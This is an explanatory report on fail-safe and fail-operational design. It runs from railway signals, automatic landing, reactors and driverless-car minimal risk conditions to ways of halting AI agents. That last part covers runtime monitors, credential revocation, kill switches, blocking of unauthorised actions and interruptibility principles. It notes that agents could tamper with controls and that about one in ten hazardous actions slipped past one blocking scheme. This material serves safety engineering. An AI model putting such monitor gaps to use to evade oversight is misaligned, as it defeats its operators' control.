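# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for AI agents, and the minimal risk condition

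## Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways to prepare a system for the failure of one of its parts. A fail-safe system enters a state where it can do little or no harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps working, because stopping would be dangerous. Railway signalling is an example of fail-safe design, and automatic landing in thick fog is an example of fail-operational design. Automated driving has added a third idea, the minimal risk condition, which is the stable condition a vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip.

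These ideas come from the engineering of physical machines, but they also apply to software now that companies give continuing work to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent might watch a company's servers and restart those that hang. When such an agent goes wrong, its operator has to decide whether to stop the work or keep it going by some other means. Railway and aircraft engineers have faced this decision for much longer.

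### The terms

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. This includes both loss of function and malfunction. A lift motor that stops working has lost its function, while one that drives the lift past the top floor has malfunctioned. AI agents fail in both ways, but malfunction is harder to handle because the agent keeps running and issuing commands.

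In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a design mistake or a broken part. It produces an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system. A failure occurs only when the system's behaviour departs from what its makers specified or its users expect. Protective devices act in the interval between error and failure, if there is one.

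A safe state is a condition of the system and its surroundings in which the risk is acceptable and can stay acceptable for as long as needed. In a lift, for example, cable tension holds the brakes off the guide rails. If the cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails and the car stays in place until someone lets the passengers out.

Fail-safe design makes a failure lead to a safe state. On one common type of semaphore signal, a horizontal arm means stop, and a wire pulls the arm upwards to show that the line is clear. If the wire snaps, gravity brings the arm back to horizontal, without anyone or anything having to detect the break or decide what to do. Bloomfield and Rushby count it as a safe failure when a failed train comes to a halt, but the railway still loses the use of the train until someone recovers it.

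"Fail-safe" has a wider sense in aviation. Under the FAA's fail-safe design concept, designers must assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however unlikely, and must show that the result is not catastrophic. The listed techniques include backup systems that let a function continue, so an aeroplane that keeps flying after losing an engine counts as fail-safe. The rest of this report uses the term in its narrower sense, in which the failure ends in a safe state.

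Three more terms describe what a system does when stopping is not good enough. A fail-passive system disengages without causing a disturbance and leaves the task to someone else, as when an autopilot disconnects and leaves the aeroplane flying steadily. A fail-operational system continues the function with whatever parts still work. A system in a degraded mode also continues, but with reduced speed, scope or permissions. Automatic landing has examples of all three.

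### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system flies the aeroplane down the approach, through the flare (the raising of the nose just before touchdown) and onto the runway. In its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as landing by hand. The strictest rules apply in the worst visibility, where the pilot works to a very low decision height or to none. The decision height is the height of the wheels above the runway by which the pilot must begin a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) unless they can see enough to land.

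If a fault appears during an automatic landing when the aeroplane is 20 metres up, a fail-passive system, as defined in EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), leaves the aeroplane in trim and on its path but does not complete the landing. The pilot takes the controls, then lands by hand or goes around. Such a system usually has either one autopilot with monitors that detect its faults or two autopilots whose outputs are compared. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows it to lose automatic control below the decision height no more than once in a thousand approaches. It must also detect and neutralise all but the rarest failures before they noticeably disturb the flight. The permitted rate of lost control is lenient by aviation standards, but it is tolerable because a pilot is ready to take over.

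A fail-operational system completes the landing after a failure. If one of three autopilots drops out, the two that still agree carry on. The system is then fail-passive. If the remaining two disagree, there is no majority to show which is right, and the pilot has to take over. EASA wants total loss of the system close to the ground to be "extremely remote", which in the FAA's usage means at most a few occurrences in the combined service life of every aeroplane of a type. The European rules also call for special precautions so that the redundant units cannot all disengage at once. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both the main system and its backup.

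A fail-operational system has a second threshold, the alert height, which must be at least 30 metres (100 feet) for the lowest approaches. If a redundant unit fails above the alert height, the crew abandon the approach unless they can revert to a higher decision height. If it fails below, EASA's procedure is for the crew to ignore the failure and continue. EASA's definitions do not explain why, but the reason is probably the balance of risks. At an ordinary descent rate of around 700 feet a minute, the last 100 feet take roughly ten seconds. A second failure in that time is very unlikely, while a go-around from so low has its own hazards, including contact with the runway. Higher up, the aircraft has room to climb away, and continuing would mean relying for longer on equipment without a backup.

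Reverting to a higher decision height is a degraded mode, although the European rules do not use that term. The aeroplane may still land automatically, but the pilot must see the runway sooner.

The decision height also determines which class of system the aeroplane must carry. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.113 Installed equipment* (2022) accepts a fail-passive system for decision heights of 15 metres (50 feet) or more. Below that, the system must be fail-operational, but it may be a hybrid that combines a fail-passive autopilot with an independent guidance display that lets the pilot finish the landing by hand. If there is no decision height, a hybrid is not acceptable and the automatic system itself must be fail-operational.

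The difference is due to what the pilot can see. For decision heights between 15 and 30 metres, the national authority sets the minimum visibility so that a pilot can land by hand, with acceptable safety, if the system fails below that height. With no decision height, the pilot need not have seen the runway before touchdown. The autopilot can fail in the same ways in both cases, but in the second the pilot can't be relied on to take over, and a fail-passive system depends on someone who can.

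### How rare a catastrophic failure must be

A general rule underlies these. The FAA classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur even once in the combined service life of all aeroplanes of that type. It must also not result from any single failure, however improbable that failure is.

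Bloomfield and Rushby explain where the familiar limit of about one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹) comes from. All the aeroplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights in their service life, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes. For the event not to occur in that time, its rate can be no higher than this limit.

No one can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Aircraft makers therefore also examine the design until they have strong grounds to think it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate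 that if this examination yields 95 per cent confidence, *n* hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Ten thousand hours of testing can then support a prediction for the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet might fly in its first year, and experience in service extends the prediction further.

They consider this route closed to machine learning at present. Training produces a model's internal workings, and no one understands them in the detail that such an examination needs. Not every agent needs to meet a figure like aviation's, however. Bloomfield and Rushby associate "modest" assurance with one failure in a million and "weak" assurance with one in a thousand, though they say that matching such levels to AI risks is speculative. The weak figure would probably be enough for an agent that sorts invoices. The aviation figure becomes relevant where an agent's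 failure could kill people and no other safeguard would prevent the deaths.

### One plant with both classes

The classes apply to functions rather than to whole installations, as a nuclear reactor shows. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop under gravity and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, ending it within seconds. This shutdown function is fail-safe in much the same way as the semaphore arm.

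Reactor cooling, unlike shutdown, must be fail-operational, because fission products go on decaying and giving off heat after the chain reaction has ended. This heat is roughly 6 per cent of full thermal power in the first moments and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts thermal, that is about 180 megawatts at first and 15 megawatts the next day, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the fail-safe function worked as intended and automatically shut down the running reactors when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, a common-cause failure, and three cores melted in the following days.

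An engineer who asked only whether the plant could be stopped would have concluded that it could, and missed the functions that had to keep running. An agent that runs several services for a company may also combine functions that can stop for a week with functions that cannot stop for even a minute.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Even when a system should stop, it can do so in more than one way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

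- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once. A saw blade under a category 0 stop coasts to rest unless it has a separate brake.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A heavy centrifuge can use its own motor to slow down far sooner than it would by coasting.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on. A robot arm can then go on holding a part in place while a worker adjusts something nearby.

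For an emergency stop, the standard permits only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. A category 1 stop is gentler and often quicker, but it relies on the drive and its controls for the seconds the machine takes to slow, so it is a poor choice if they have failed. A category 0 stop needs almost no part of the machine to be working, but it may leave a load hanging or let it fall if the designer has not fitted a brake that works without power.

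The operator of an AI agent has roughly the same three options, although the parallel is this reference's own. The operator can kill the process and revoke its credentials at once, let it finish or undo the current step before revoking its credentials, or pause it with its credentials and memory intact.

### Sorting a function

Three questions, asked in order, are enough to classify most functions. The order is this report's own and does not come from the aviation rules described above.

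1. Is there a state in which nothing more need be done?
2. Can the parts that still work reach that state before harm occurs?
3. How long can the system stay there?

If no safe state exists, the function has to be fail-operational, or someone else has to be ready to take it over. If one exists, the requirement depends on whether something must keep working to reach it. Gravity takes the semaphore arm to its safe state unaided. An aeroplane near the ground also has a safe state, at rest on the runway, but something has to fly it there. If a pilot can do so, the automatic system may be fail-passive. Otherwise it must be fail-operational, but only for the seconds it takes the aeroplane to land and slow down.

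The third question is meant to identify states that seem safe but stay safe only for a limited time. Someone inside a lift car clamped to its rails is fine for an hour, but much less so after a day. In such cases stopping only delays the danger, so the design must include whatever comes next.

| Function, and what has failed | State in which nothing more need be done | Can the working parts reach it? | How long can it last? | Class |
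|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signal, broken wire | Arm at stop | Yes, by gravity | Indefinitely | Fail-safe |
| Automatic landing, decision height of 20 m, autopilot fault | At rest on the runway | Yes, if the pilot takes over | Indefinitely | Fail-passive |
| Automatic landing, no decision height, autopilot fault | At rest on the runway | Only if the automatic system keeps working | Indefinitely | Fail-operational, briefly |
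| Reactor chain reaction, loss of power | Control rods in the core | Yes, by gravity | As long as the rods stay in | Fail-safe |
| Reactor cooling, pump fault | None until the fuel needs no pumped cooling, often years later | Not in time | Does not arise | Fail-operational |

The answers depend on circumstances as much as on equipment, as the two landing rows show. An engineer who changes the circumstances by adding or removing a competent person may have to reclassify the function.

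### Runtime assurance

The second question applies only if some part of the system is still trustworthy. Runtime assurance supplies that part when the main component is too complex to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues developed its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Simplex has an unverified main controller, a simpler verified fallback, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in command.

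1. The designers set a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from any obstacle.
2. They work out the set of conditions from which the fallback can always keep the system within that limit. Call this set *R*.
3. In each control cycle the main controller proposes a command, and the monitor measures the current condition of the system.
4. The monitor calculates whether the system would still be inside *R* at the end of the cycle if the command went through. If so, it passes the command on.
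5. If not, it switches to the fallback, which brings the system back well inside *R* or holds it in a safe state. Some designs then return control to the main controller, and others wait for a person.

A warehouse vehicle might have an unverified learned controller, a motor that cannot drive it faster than 4 metres per second, and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, which is 4 metres at full speed. If the monitor and brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, the vehicle travels another metre before it starts to slow. A sensor error of up to half a metre adds another half metre, so the monitor must switch to the fallback when an obstacle is 5.5 metres ahead. A vehicle moving at full speed 2 metres from a wall is already outside *R*, because no fallback can prevent the collision.

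Bloomfield and Rushby favour architectures of this general kind because these can give strong assurance for a whole system while assuming little about the AI inside it. The learned controller can be opaque because the assurance depends on the monitor and the fallback, which can be simple enough for the design examination that aviation relies on.

Runtime assurance depends on having a fallback already known to be safe. *R* is defined by what the fallback can do, so without one there is no *R*, and the monitor has nothing to switch to. The warehouse vehicle can use a brake as its fallback because standing still in a warehouse is harmless. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be another controller that can fly it.

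Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fault tolerance depends on safety requirements definite enough for a monitor to recognise when the system is breaking them. A monitor can check the distance to an obstacle, but it may not be able to tell whether an agent's change to a company's accounts is harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that in many physical systems the monitor has to perceive its surroundings, as when a self-driving car's monitor needs to see other vehicles, and that such a monitor is hard to build without machine learning. Part of the monitor is then as difficult to verify as the controller it watches. They propose adding diverse sensors and further layers of simpler monitors, so that the system relies less on the learned parts, though it still has to trust them to some degree.

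## The minimal risk condition in automated driving

A fail-passive landing system relies on a pilot to take over, but a driverless car has nobody in that role, so engineers needed a term for the condition the car itself must reach when it cannot continue. The most widely used definition is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document better known as J3016. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely when it cannot or should not finish its trip.

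The definition requires the vehicle to be stationary and its risk to be lower than it would otherwise have been. It sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, unlike the definition of a safe state, which requires the risk to be acceptable.

### Operational design domain, fallback and levels

The operational design domain is the set of conditions an automated driving system is designed to work in, which can include types of road, weather, times of day and geographical limits. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at any hour, in any weather except heavy snow. If the car meets a blizzard, nothing in it has failed, but it needs a way to reach a minimal risk condition as much as a car with a broken sensor does.

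Fallback is the response to either event. Under J3016, a person performing the fallback may continue driving manually or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the automated system may only bring it to a minimal risk condition.

J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system may be good at the first and incapable of the second. Responsibility for fallback separates Level 3 from Level 4 on its 0-to-5 scale of automation. At both levels, the system does all the driving within its domain. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. For example, if a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, the person steers around it and the car never needs a minimal risk condition. At Level 4, the system has to reach that condition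 itself. Its designers may even prevent passengers from taking over if a hurried takeover would make a crash more likely.

Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder. J3016 still classes them as Level 3, because a Level 4 system must be able to do so whenever necessary within its operational design domain.

If fallback fails because the person at Level 3 never responds, or because a failure completely disables the automated system, a separate vehicle function can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from reaching a minimal risk condition. A car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on may therefore be in a minimal risk condition or not, depending on which part of the vehicle stopped it.

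Level 3 is roughly equivalent to a fail-passive automatic landing system, although its driver gets more warning than a pilot might. Level 4 has to be fail-operational, but only until the car has stopped.

### From trigger to standstill

The minimal risk manoeuvre is the set of actions that brings the vehicle to the minimal risk condition. An AI agent's counterpart would be a wind-down, the ordered steps that bring its work to a halt. Suppose a Level 4 taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when its main electrical supply fails. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), govern several of the steps that follow.

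1. **Detection.** The system diagnoses the fault. The EU rules also require it to recognise the boundaries of its domain and to anticipate leaving it.
2. **Assessment.** The system works out what it can still do. Here a backup supply keeps the computers, steering and brakes working. If the fault had affected the brakes, the plan would have to allow for the braking that remained.
3. **Choice of place.** The taxi might stop where it is, cross to the shoulder or drive back to its depot. The EU rules call for "the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road.
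4. **Warning.** The system tells the passengers and any remote operator, and signals to other road users with the hazard lights.
5. **Braking.** The system slows the car, aiming for no more than 4 metres per second every second unless the failure is severe. At that rate the taxi stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. A car at 120 km/h would need more than 8 seconds and about 140 metres.
6. **Holding.** The car stays put and calls for help.

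A stop in the current lane needs little more than working brakes. To reach the shoulder, the system must also detect the next lane, find a large enough gap in the traffic, steer, and stay powered for longer. Safer stopping places tend to demand more of a system that has just had a failure, just as a category 1 stop demands more of a machine's drive than a category 0 stop does.

### The rules

Under the EU regulation, a car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its domain or when a failure prevents it from driving, and it must aim to do so after an accident. Passengers must be able to request the manoeuvre, and so may an on-board or remote operator if the design includes one. After an accident, the car may not resume normal operation until the system's own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe to operate.

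The regulation is inconsistent about what the manoeuvre achieves. It defines the manoeuvre as aiming to stop the vehicle "in a safe condition", but it defines the minimal risk condition only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. "The safest possible place" is also a relative standard, because the least dangerous place within reach meets it even if that place is dangerous.

The car can leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. These rules do not allow a remote operator to drive the car, but the operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

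The amending *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) keeps these definitions and adds rules for automated valet parking. A car that is parking itself must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself. It need not do so if a momentary positioning error only makes it seem to have left its domain. A driver can end the condition by switching to manual mode.

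ISO 23793-1, a 2024 international standard, covers the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the stop in lane. A second part, on stopping on the shoulder, is still a draft. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) reports that the standard always requires a person to interact with the system before the car can leave the minimal risk condition and resume driving, whereas the EU wording lets the car do so by itself. In Germany, a technical supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the stranded car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car cannot leave the condition by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

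The newest rules are in UN Regulation No. 185. It is the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its drafters submitted a parallel global technical regulation for a vote the same month. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe both as relying more on a safety case (a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe) and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The regulation will not bind every country. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July exempts parties to the underlying agreement that object to the regulation or choose not to apply it.

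The drafting papers for the UN rules replace "minimal" with "mitigated". An amendment of 12 May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), changes "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The summary gives no reason. One plausible reason is that "mitigated" is more accurate, since a car stopped in a motorway lane may have reduced its risk without bringing it anywhere near a minimum. SAE may make a similar change to its own document, J3016. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has written about J3016 for years, calls that possible change unfortunate.

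The UN drafters left open much of what counts as an acceptable minimal risk condition. According to proposed guidance in the GlobalAutoRegs database, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The drafters expect the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Their examples range from stopping in its lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

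The reporting rules are similarly open. In April 2026 SAE submitted a note, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on when manufacturers must report that a car failed to reach the condition. SAE observed that the text did not require a report if the car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation did not define an unsafe place. The text also did not require a report for conflicts that occurred while the car was in the condition. If the adopted text kept this approach, authorities would need other sources to learn about cars that stopped somewhere dangerous. The drafters amended the fallback requirements again before the vote, so the final wording may differ.

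### When a stopped car is not safe

Kröger, a safety engineer at ETH Zurich, and Brettin, a researcher on remotely operated vehicles at TU Braunschweig, ask what the remote operator should do after the car has come to a standstill, the point where most of the literature ends. They consider only privately owned cars.

The paper first lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in three groups. The first group covers failures within the car's operational design domain, such as a collision, a software error, a lost radio link, flash ice or an object on the road. The second covers the limits of that domain, for instance when a car leaves it and no driver takes over. The third covers events that the designers did not consider, including misbehaving passengers and combinations of events that seemed too unlikely to plan for.

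They then drew "scenario trees" for five of these reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches on yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees can show that an outcome is possible but not how often to expect it.

In most cases, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or outside its design conditions, which led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a time, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because moving was less risky than staying where it was.

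They stress that a minimal risk condition, the least risky state available at the time, may still be riskier than anyone would accept. The risk can also increase. A road shoulder that is quiet at noon may be busy in the evening rush, so they advise ending the condition as soon as possible.

The operator may then have no good option. There is a strong reason to move a car out of a motorway lane, but the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve, or the movement may surprise drivers who have got used to the car being stationary. The operator has to weigh these risks using mainly data from the car that has just failed, may have spent hours watching uneventful screens, and may be responsible for several cars.

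Kröger and Brettin found little guidance in the EU and national rules, which require the cause to be gone before the car drives on. They found no instructions for a car whose fault persists, or for partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that otherwise works. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

A further question is whether a car should enter a place where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design rule that a vehicle's operational design domain should extend only as far as its ability to reach an adequate minimal risk condition. In its example, a car meets roadworks outside its domain and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection degrades halfway,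 the operator cannot control the car properly and the automated system is in a place it was not designed to handle, so neither can carry out a proper manoeuvre.

Braking alone is not always an adequate substitute. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the strategy could be considered unsafe under their assumptions.

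What would make a minimal risk condition acceptable? Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, which names three factors:

- how often manoeuvres occur
- how risky the resulting position is
- how quickly someone resolves it

How often cars stop and how long they wait to be cleared may make a bad position tolerable or a good one intolerable. These two factors also determine how many cars are standing still at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car stops once in 100 hours of driving and waits six minutes for help, an average of about one car is standing at any moment. If stops become ten times as frequent and each lasts ten times as long, the number rises to about 90.

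### Two failures in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching roughly 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

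The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was supposed to pull over after such an impact, and it tried to do so. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay stopped after this kind of crash.

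The taxi had already stopped when it began the manoeuvre, and staying there would have been much safer for her than going to the kerb. The system chose the manoeuvre based on a wrong account of what had just happened. After a collision, there is particular reason to doubt a car's picture of its surroundings. The EU rule on accidents requires the car both to stop and to aim for a minimal risk condition, but does not specifically require it to check first whether someone is trapped, so the rule does not settle whether the car should stay where it is.

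The second case involved many cars and no known injuries. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Smith recounts that driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes, where some blocked others.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith quotes the explanation Waymo gave on 23 December. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. The figure of 7,000 is evidence that the cars could usually cope, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of times a car stopped and waited too long, which isn't given.

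The power cut worsened two of the three factors. It made requests more frequent, and because all the cars relied on one pool of remote staff, the extra requests also made each wait longer. An estimate that treated the stops as independent events would have missed this. Smith speculates that a badly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain. He also raises the possibility that the outage cut the wireless links or that the cars rejected the advice they received, but Waymo's account suggests that the queue caused the delays.

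Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by improving its emergency planning. The update should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it helps less with other events that confuse hundreds of cars at once, such as an earthquake. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for planning that allows for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

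### A floor for what counts

Smith had proposed a fix for the underlying definition several years earlier, in an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). He wants J3016 to distinguish the attainable condition from the expected condition. The attainable condition is the state the automated system can reach given every constraint, including its own faults. The expected condition is the state it should reach given constraints in the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not in the automated system itself.

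If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the traffic lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys the automated system's sensors, the system can no longer see whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The rest of the car still works and the shoulder is free, so the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, and a system that stops in the lane has failed to reach it.

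Smith uses the expected condition as a minimum standard. A car that cannot finish its trip should stop outside the active traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. The standard is the same however well the manufacturer designed the system, so a car without an adequate backup power supply has to meet the same expectation as a car that has one.

Without such a floor, he argues, the definition of Level 4 is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that stops has reached it. A system that stops in its lane whenever the driver ignores a request to intervene would then qualify as Level 4. That has long been the standard example of Level 3, so Level 3 would no longer exist as a separate category.

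J3016 partly addresses this problem with its failure mitigation strategy, which distinguishes some in-lane stops from a minimal risk condition. But it assigns that strategy to the vehicle, not the automated system. So if a damaged automated system still stops the vehicle in its lane, as in the deer example, that stop can count as a minimal risk condition under J3016's definition. Smith would class it as failure mitigation.

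He concedes that it is hard to say where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a car designed from the start to drive itself. He replies that J3016 already makes this distinction when it defines failure mitigation, so his proposal does not introduce the difficulty.

The Cruise crash, which happened after Smith wrote his essay, suggests another difficulty. The taxi moved in order to leave the traffic lane, which is roughly what the floor requires. A person trapped under the car is part of the driving environment, so the exception would have excused the taxi from moving, but the system did not detect that the exception applied. The floor therefore works better as a standard for classifying systems and judging their stops than as an instruction for the car to follow. Smith mainly uses it as a standard. He also says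 that failing to meet the floor is not enough by itself to condemn a system or to show that its maker misclassified it.

Waymo's stops during the blackout are easier to judge. Its cars crossed junctions with dark signals thousands of times, so the junctions were passable. Where a car stood in a lane only because it was waiting for a reply, the constraint was the automated system and its remote support, and the stop falls below the floor. Smith's conclusion is more guarded because he did not know what the cars do while they wait. If they keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, he considers them Level 4. If they pause in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label, even though nobody is in the driver's seat.

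Neither the 2021 edition of J3016 nor the proposed UN guidance sets such a minimum, as both list a stop in the current lane among the possible outcomes. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, goes further in one respect. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and requires that, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system be capable of changing lanes during its manoeuvre. This gives the system a way to leave the traffic lane, which a system that can only brake lacks.

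## The view that an AI agent can simply be stopped

On the simplest view of AI agents, an operator can cut an agent off at any moment, and the agent is then in a safe state because a halted program, unlike a car stopped in a motorway lane, does not block traffic. Fail-safe design would then be enough, and the operator could use the equivalent of a category 0 stop, with no wind-down first.

### The case for a plain stop

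An agent works in separate steps. In each step, the model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. If the program blocks the next action, the agent stops. This may leave a task half done, but no part of the agent has to keep working to bring it to a stop, whereas a moving taxi needs working brakes until it comes to rest.

Most of the work can also wait. If an agent is halfway through a literature review or a month's expense claims, its operator can switch it off until Monday and lose little except time. An unnecessary stop then does little harm, so the operator can stop the agent on slight evidence. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £500, and an agent that has gone wrong will do £100,000 of damage unless someone stops it. If *p* is the probability that the agent has gone wrong, stopping it is the better choice when 100,000*p* is greater than 500(1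 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 0.5 per cent. If an unnecessary stop also cost £100,000, stopping would be the better choice only when a fault was more likely than not.

A plain stop is also easier to verify than a wind-down. A wind-down has to suit whatever the agent was doing when the fault appeared, and every extra step can fail. Ten independent steps that each work 99 per cent of the time will all work only about 90 per cent of the time. Revoking a credential is one step, and the operator can rehearse it every week. In runtime assurance terms, a plain stop is a fallback that does nothing. If doing nothing never breaks the safety limit, this fallback works from every condition within that limit, so the monitor only needs to check the next action and doesn't have to calculate how early to intervene.

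The last argument is that engineers can make an agent's access lapse unless something renews it. If its credentials expire every five minutes, the agent loses access within five minutes when the monitor crashes, the network link breaks or the operator is absent. This works like the semaphore arm, with renewal in place of the wire. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, which halts a request, an agent or a whole customer account by blocking the credentials it needs. The article also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation.

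Denial by default can also apply to single actions. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that benchmarks and product metrics reward agents for going ahead when they should pause. Under its scheme, software blocks the agent's next action if a required input is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact step. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to ask which Sarah, how much and why. The block comes before the action because it may be impossible to restore a deleted record or reverse a completed payment.

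In preliminary tests on 144 scenarios with seven families of models, the scheme blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. Usability was 75 to 92 per cent in scenarios where the action was authorised. Because about one in ten hazardous actions still got through, the claim that an agent without permission does no further harm is true only for actions that the rules identify as needing permission.

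### Guidance on interruptibility

In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and government institutes to agree on priorities for AI safety. One of the ten principles in their guidance on agents is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause an agent, redirect it, stop it or reverse its actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Developers should put these controls outside the agent's own reasoning and offer a range of interventions, from slowing the agent down to terminating it. The organisation that deploys the agent should decide how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each intervention.

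The guidance also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. If an agent has sent wrong refunds to 300 customers, revoking its credentials prevents more but doesn't correct those already sent. Someone with the necessary records and authority has to find and correct them. If an effect is irreversible, as when a customer has already read a confidential email, people can only limit the consequences.

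Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents that trade and delegate tasks, rather than in a single system. They propose confining such agents to a controlled market with circuit breakers like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange. A breaker might trip when transactions between agents suddenly multiply or when one group of agents takes an unusual share of resources. The response could range from higher fees and rate limits for a few agents to a pause on "all non-essential agentic activity". Full operation would resume once the anomaly was diagnosed and, if necessary, brought under control.

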